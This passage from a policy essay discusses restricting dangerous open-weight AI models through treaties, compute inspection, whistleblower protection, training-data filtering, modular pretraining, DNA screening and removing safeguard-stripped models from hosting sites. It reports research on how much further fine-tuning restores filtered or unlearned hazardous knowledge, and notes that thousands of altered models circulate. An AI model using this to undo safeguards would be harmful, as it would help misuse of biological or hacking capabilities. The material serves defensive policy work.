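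Bostrom and colleagues note that requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because any one member can then block a good step. If ten countries each have an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all ten ratify is only 35%. If eight are enough, the chance rises to 93%, but two countries with laboratories may then remain outside the treaty. A sensible compromise would require ratification only by the countries that could soon build the dangerous model, which at present means at least the United States and China, and let others join later. A legislature in either country could do much the same without a treaty by passing a ban that takes effect when the other country passes a matching one.

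Each government also has to believe that the other's developers face the same standard, and shared tests could help. American and British testers have already examined Kimi K3 together, and Bessent's proposed exchange could be a start with China. The two sides could agree on the rules for a trial with harmless laboratory tasks and let observers watch, without exchanging dangerous biological data. Shared tests would make it less likely that one laboratory publishes because of its own mistake, but a flaw in the common test would mislead everyone, so each side should keep some tests of its own.

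Hedlin argues that the United States would be more persuasive if it published leading open models itself, because both sides would then give up something comparable. If Washington proposed limits on open weights while only Chinese companies had models good enough to be affected, Beijing could see the plan as a pretext for crippling its industry. He also wants the United States to share methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Awkwardly, his argument implies that an American company would have to publish a model close to the dangerous threshold to strengthen the case for a limit.

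If someone breaks a ban on releasing a model, anyone can see the weights online, but by then the harm is permanent. A breach of a ban on development is hidden, but inspectors who find it early can still stop the training. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much power and so many chips, and inspectors could compare chip sales with the chips they count on site.

Occasional visits by inspectors would not be enough, because a training run could finish between them. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 could exceed MIRI's limit in three days. Inspectors would need devices that continuously record how the chips are used, and both sides would have to trust that the devices could not be fooled and would not leak commercial or military secrets. No country has yet accepted such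 monitoring by a rival.

**Protecting people who report breaches.** Insiders may notice breaches that meters don't detect. The curse helps inspectors here, because one person is enough to reveal a secret project. If 200 people work on it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. But fear can reduce each person's chance of reporting almost to zero. Foreign governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected. A treaty could make people more likely to report by guaranteeing them asylum, an income and a confidential way to reach inspectors. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it cannot protect engineers in China.

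### Biological risk as a place to begin

Dario Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he makes a narrow exception for biological weapons. Countries have banned them before, and he thinks even dictatorships do not want a massive bioterrorist attack.

His reason is good, because a contagious disease can return to the country that let it out. Hacking is different, since both governments use it against each other and may value the tools more than they fear them. A release ban limited to biological abilities would also require less trust than a ban on development, because each government could keep its own models and neither would have to search the other's laboratories to learn that someone had published weights. China would keep most of what Webster thinks it gains from open models, since its companies could still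 publish models that write software or answer customers' questions.

The two governments would still have to agree on how much biological help is too much, and their companies would have to remove that help from general-purpose models or keep those models closed. The ban also wouldn't stop a state from using its own closed models to make biological weapons.

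## What can still be done when a ban comes late

A release ban will often come too late for at least one dangerous model. If in January 2027 a legislature banned publishing models with strong hacking skills, people could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026.

A late ban could still prevent the release of stronger models. If the length of the hacking tasks models can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research estimates, a model published a year later could handle tasks about four times as long. Governments can also limit the harm people do with the old model. When a model proves too dangerous after its release, Tse and colleagues advise shifting the effort from the developer to surrounding organisations, such as hosting sites.

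### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can keep its next model from learning dangerous material, but methods for making a finished model forget such material work badly. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attacked these methods, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the model's weights once.

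O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering the training data instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from papers on risky biology. More than 90% of the documents passed this check, and the strictest filter removed all the rest. In the last part of training, a milder version used a second, small model to identify and keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

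The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could guess from the choices alone. In a harder version that hid the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

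The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, so a company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is unlikely to weaken this protection by accident.

The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder for such an attacker to find than computing power. Even the harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce.

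A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a summary of the relevant paper. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood both supplied information and further training. Supplying a paper may add little for an expert, who can read it without a model, but a beginner might gain more from having a model explain it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how much a large model's own knowledge matters once it can search the web.

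### Later work on filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. Kimi K3, for example, has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

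In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of that text. To bring a model with about a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

But that was only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the original training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than a hundred times as much. The two tests measure different things, which may explain part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text partly by picking up its style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer factual questions. Until researchers use the same tests on large models, a regulator cannot say how many months filtering would gain.

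Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as producing toxic text. But removing a whole field also removes knowledge that legitimate users need, so a model trained without virology is of little use to a vaccine laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content for a new language model, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

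### Building a model with removable parts

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic looked for a way to keep the useful knowledge without giving it to everyone. For each risky subject, they added a small module to every layer of a model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module, but training changes the module more often than the general weights. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

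They tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, hacking, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. Further training restored about as little knowledge of the subject as it did in a model trained on filtered data, but it almost completely undid a method that makes a finished model forget. Four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, so one training run can replace 16 runs on differently filtered data.

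The method also worked better than filtering when the data was badly labelled. When the researchers removed the labels from half the text, the filtered model learned the risky subjects from the unlabelled part. In the modular model, much of that knowledge still went into the right module.

An open-weight developer could publish the model without its virology module and let vetted laboratories use the complete version through its own service. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter on open weights, Amodei cited this research as a promising way to make open models safer. Thieves could still target the complete version, and the module alone would be a much smaller file to steal than the whole model.

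The largest model Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion weights, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Larger models remained better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, though they fell further behind unfiltered models of their own size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of an earlier version of the technique, predicted that such models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it.

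Neither filtering nor modules can change weights that are already public, so an attacker can keep using an older, unfiltered model. These measures help only if the next model would otherwise be clearly better at the dangerous task than the models already released. Developers therefore have reason to start filtering before their models become dangerous, since each unfiltered release increases the capability already available to attackers.

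### Defences outside the model

Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen or foreign one.

| Defence | Whom it stops | Who gets past it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Attackers who rely on known flaws | Attackers with a new flaw or a stolen password | Often weeks to write a fix, then months or years until everyone installs it |
| Screening DNA orders | People who must buy DNA from a supplier that screens | States, laboratories that make their own DNA, customers of other suppliers | Years to cover every supplier |
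| Controlling scarce materials | People who cannot make or steal the material | States, and attackers who need only common materials | Years |
| Removing altered models from hosting sites | People who want a ready-made version | People who have a copy or can alter a model themselves | Hours for a known file, but new versions keep appearing |

**Software.** AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. A defender-first window can lengthen that time, but how much this helps depends largely on how fast organisations install fixes. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 3% are still vulnerable after five months, compared with about 33% if they repair a fifth each month.

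Organisations can be slow to install fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it used. In 2022 a US government review board expected copies of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to remain vulnerable for perhaps a decade, although a fix already existed. Fixes are still worth installing after a dangerous model is public, because each one protects the organisation that installs it even if others do nothing.

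**DNA orders.** Gaps in coverage matter more for screening. If suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can look for one in the other 10%. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls for more rigorous screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. A group of large suppliers has screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still cited mandatory checks as one way a society could become more resilient.

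Unlike model weights, materials can sometimes be recovered. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country. But new controls on a common material can take many years. A bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, but Congress did not order rules on selling the fertiliser until 2007. The responsible department proposed them in 2011 and had still not completed them a decade later. If Amodei is right that AI could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, recovering or controlling materials would do little to prevent that worst case.

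### Removing altered models from hosting sites

Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face has thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Deleting them would inconvenience people who cannot alter a model themselves, as well as some criminals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals running malicious services on such models.

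Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people in 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Many had been used to make sexual images without consent. The site deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to copy the files first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and a separate website that helped people find them.

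About a tenth of the deleted models had visibly reappeared on one other site, and nobody knows how many survived elsewhere. A site gives people less time to make copies if it deletes models before announcing the removal. Removal should also work better for the largest language models, because fewer people can alter and run them.

Finding the files is harder. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a European non-profit. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a model, but altering the model changes the file, so an exact match would miss it. Casper and colleagues describe tools that compare weights to identify which model another was derived from, and hidden marks that developers can put in the weights. Both would help a site find versions that nobody has tried to disguise, though a skilled person can defeat them.

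Hosting sites also need a reason to look for banned models. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual, most of them attempts to undress or sexualise a person. A law could require large sites to check popular models and delete banned ones within a fixed time, though this would push some users towards sites abroad.

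### Whether these defences make a ban unnecessary

An opponent of bans can argue that governments should put all their effort into these defences. A ban restrains only developers who obey it, while a repaired computer or a vaccine also protects people from a model that someone has stolen or built abroad. If the defences are good enough, the ban's only effect is the loss to lawful users.

For hacking, this is a strong argument, because good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks of autumn 2026. Even if every country banned open release tomorrow, organisations would still have to make the same repairs.

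The argument fails in biology because a defence takes longer to build than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model appears that can help make a class of viruses, and an open-weight model can do the same five months later. If a defence takes 24 months to develop and distribute, starting when the closed model appears, people would be exposed for 19 months. A ban would have to delay the open weights by 19 months to close that gap, though a shorter delay would still reduce it. The delay would help little unless somebody used it to build the defence.

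Özcan and colleagues want safeguards, resilience and release standards to reinforce one another. Combining them makes more sense than choosing one, because each fails against different people. Filtering makes a model less useful to a beginner, screening may stop someone with good instructions but no DNA, and neither does much against a state.

### What to record for the next rule

After a late ban, a regulator has to choose how much of its staff's time to spend on the model that got out and how much on the next one. Deleting the most popular altered versions is worth some effort, but hunting for every copy is not. The regulator would do better to spend most of the time collecting what the next rule will need:

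- **How well people do without AI.** Beginners for the comparison group will become harder to find as more students learn laboratory work with AI.
- **What each open-weight model can do without its safeguards.** Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it for misuse before release. The regulator should keep copies of the models and tests, so that it can repeat the tests when people find better ways to use old models.
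- **What developers left out of the training data.** Developers often do not report how much they filtered or how much computing power they spent on it. This makes it hard to tell why filtering failed for gpt-oss and worked elsewhere.
- **Which models descend from which.** With a reference copy of each original, inspectors can look for altered versions later.
- **How long each step takes.** The regulator needs to know how soon altered versions appear after a release, how soon users install software fixes, and how quickly health services could distribute a vaccine.

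The regulator should also agree on the limit before anyone has a model that exceeds it. Then only the test of each new open-weight model has to fit within the lag.
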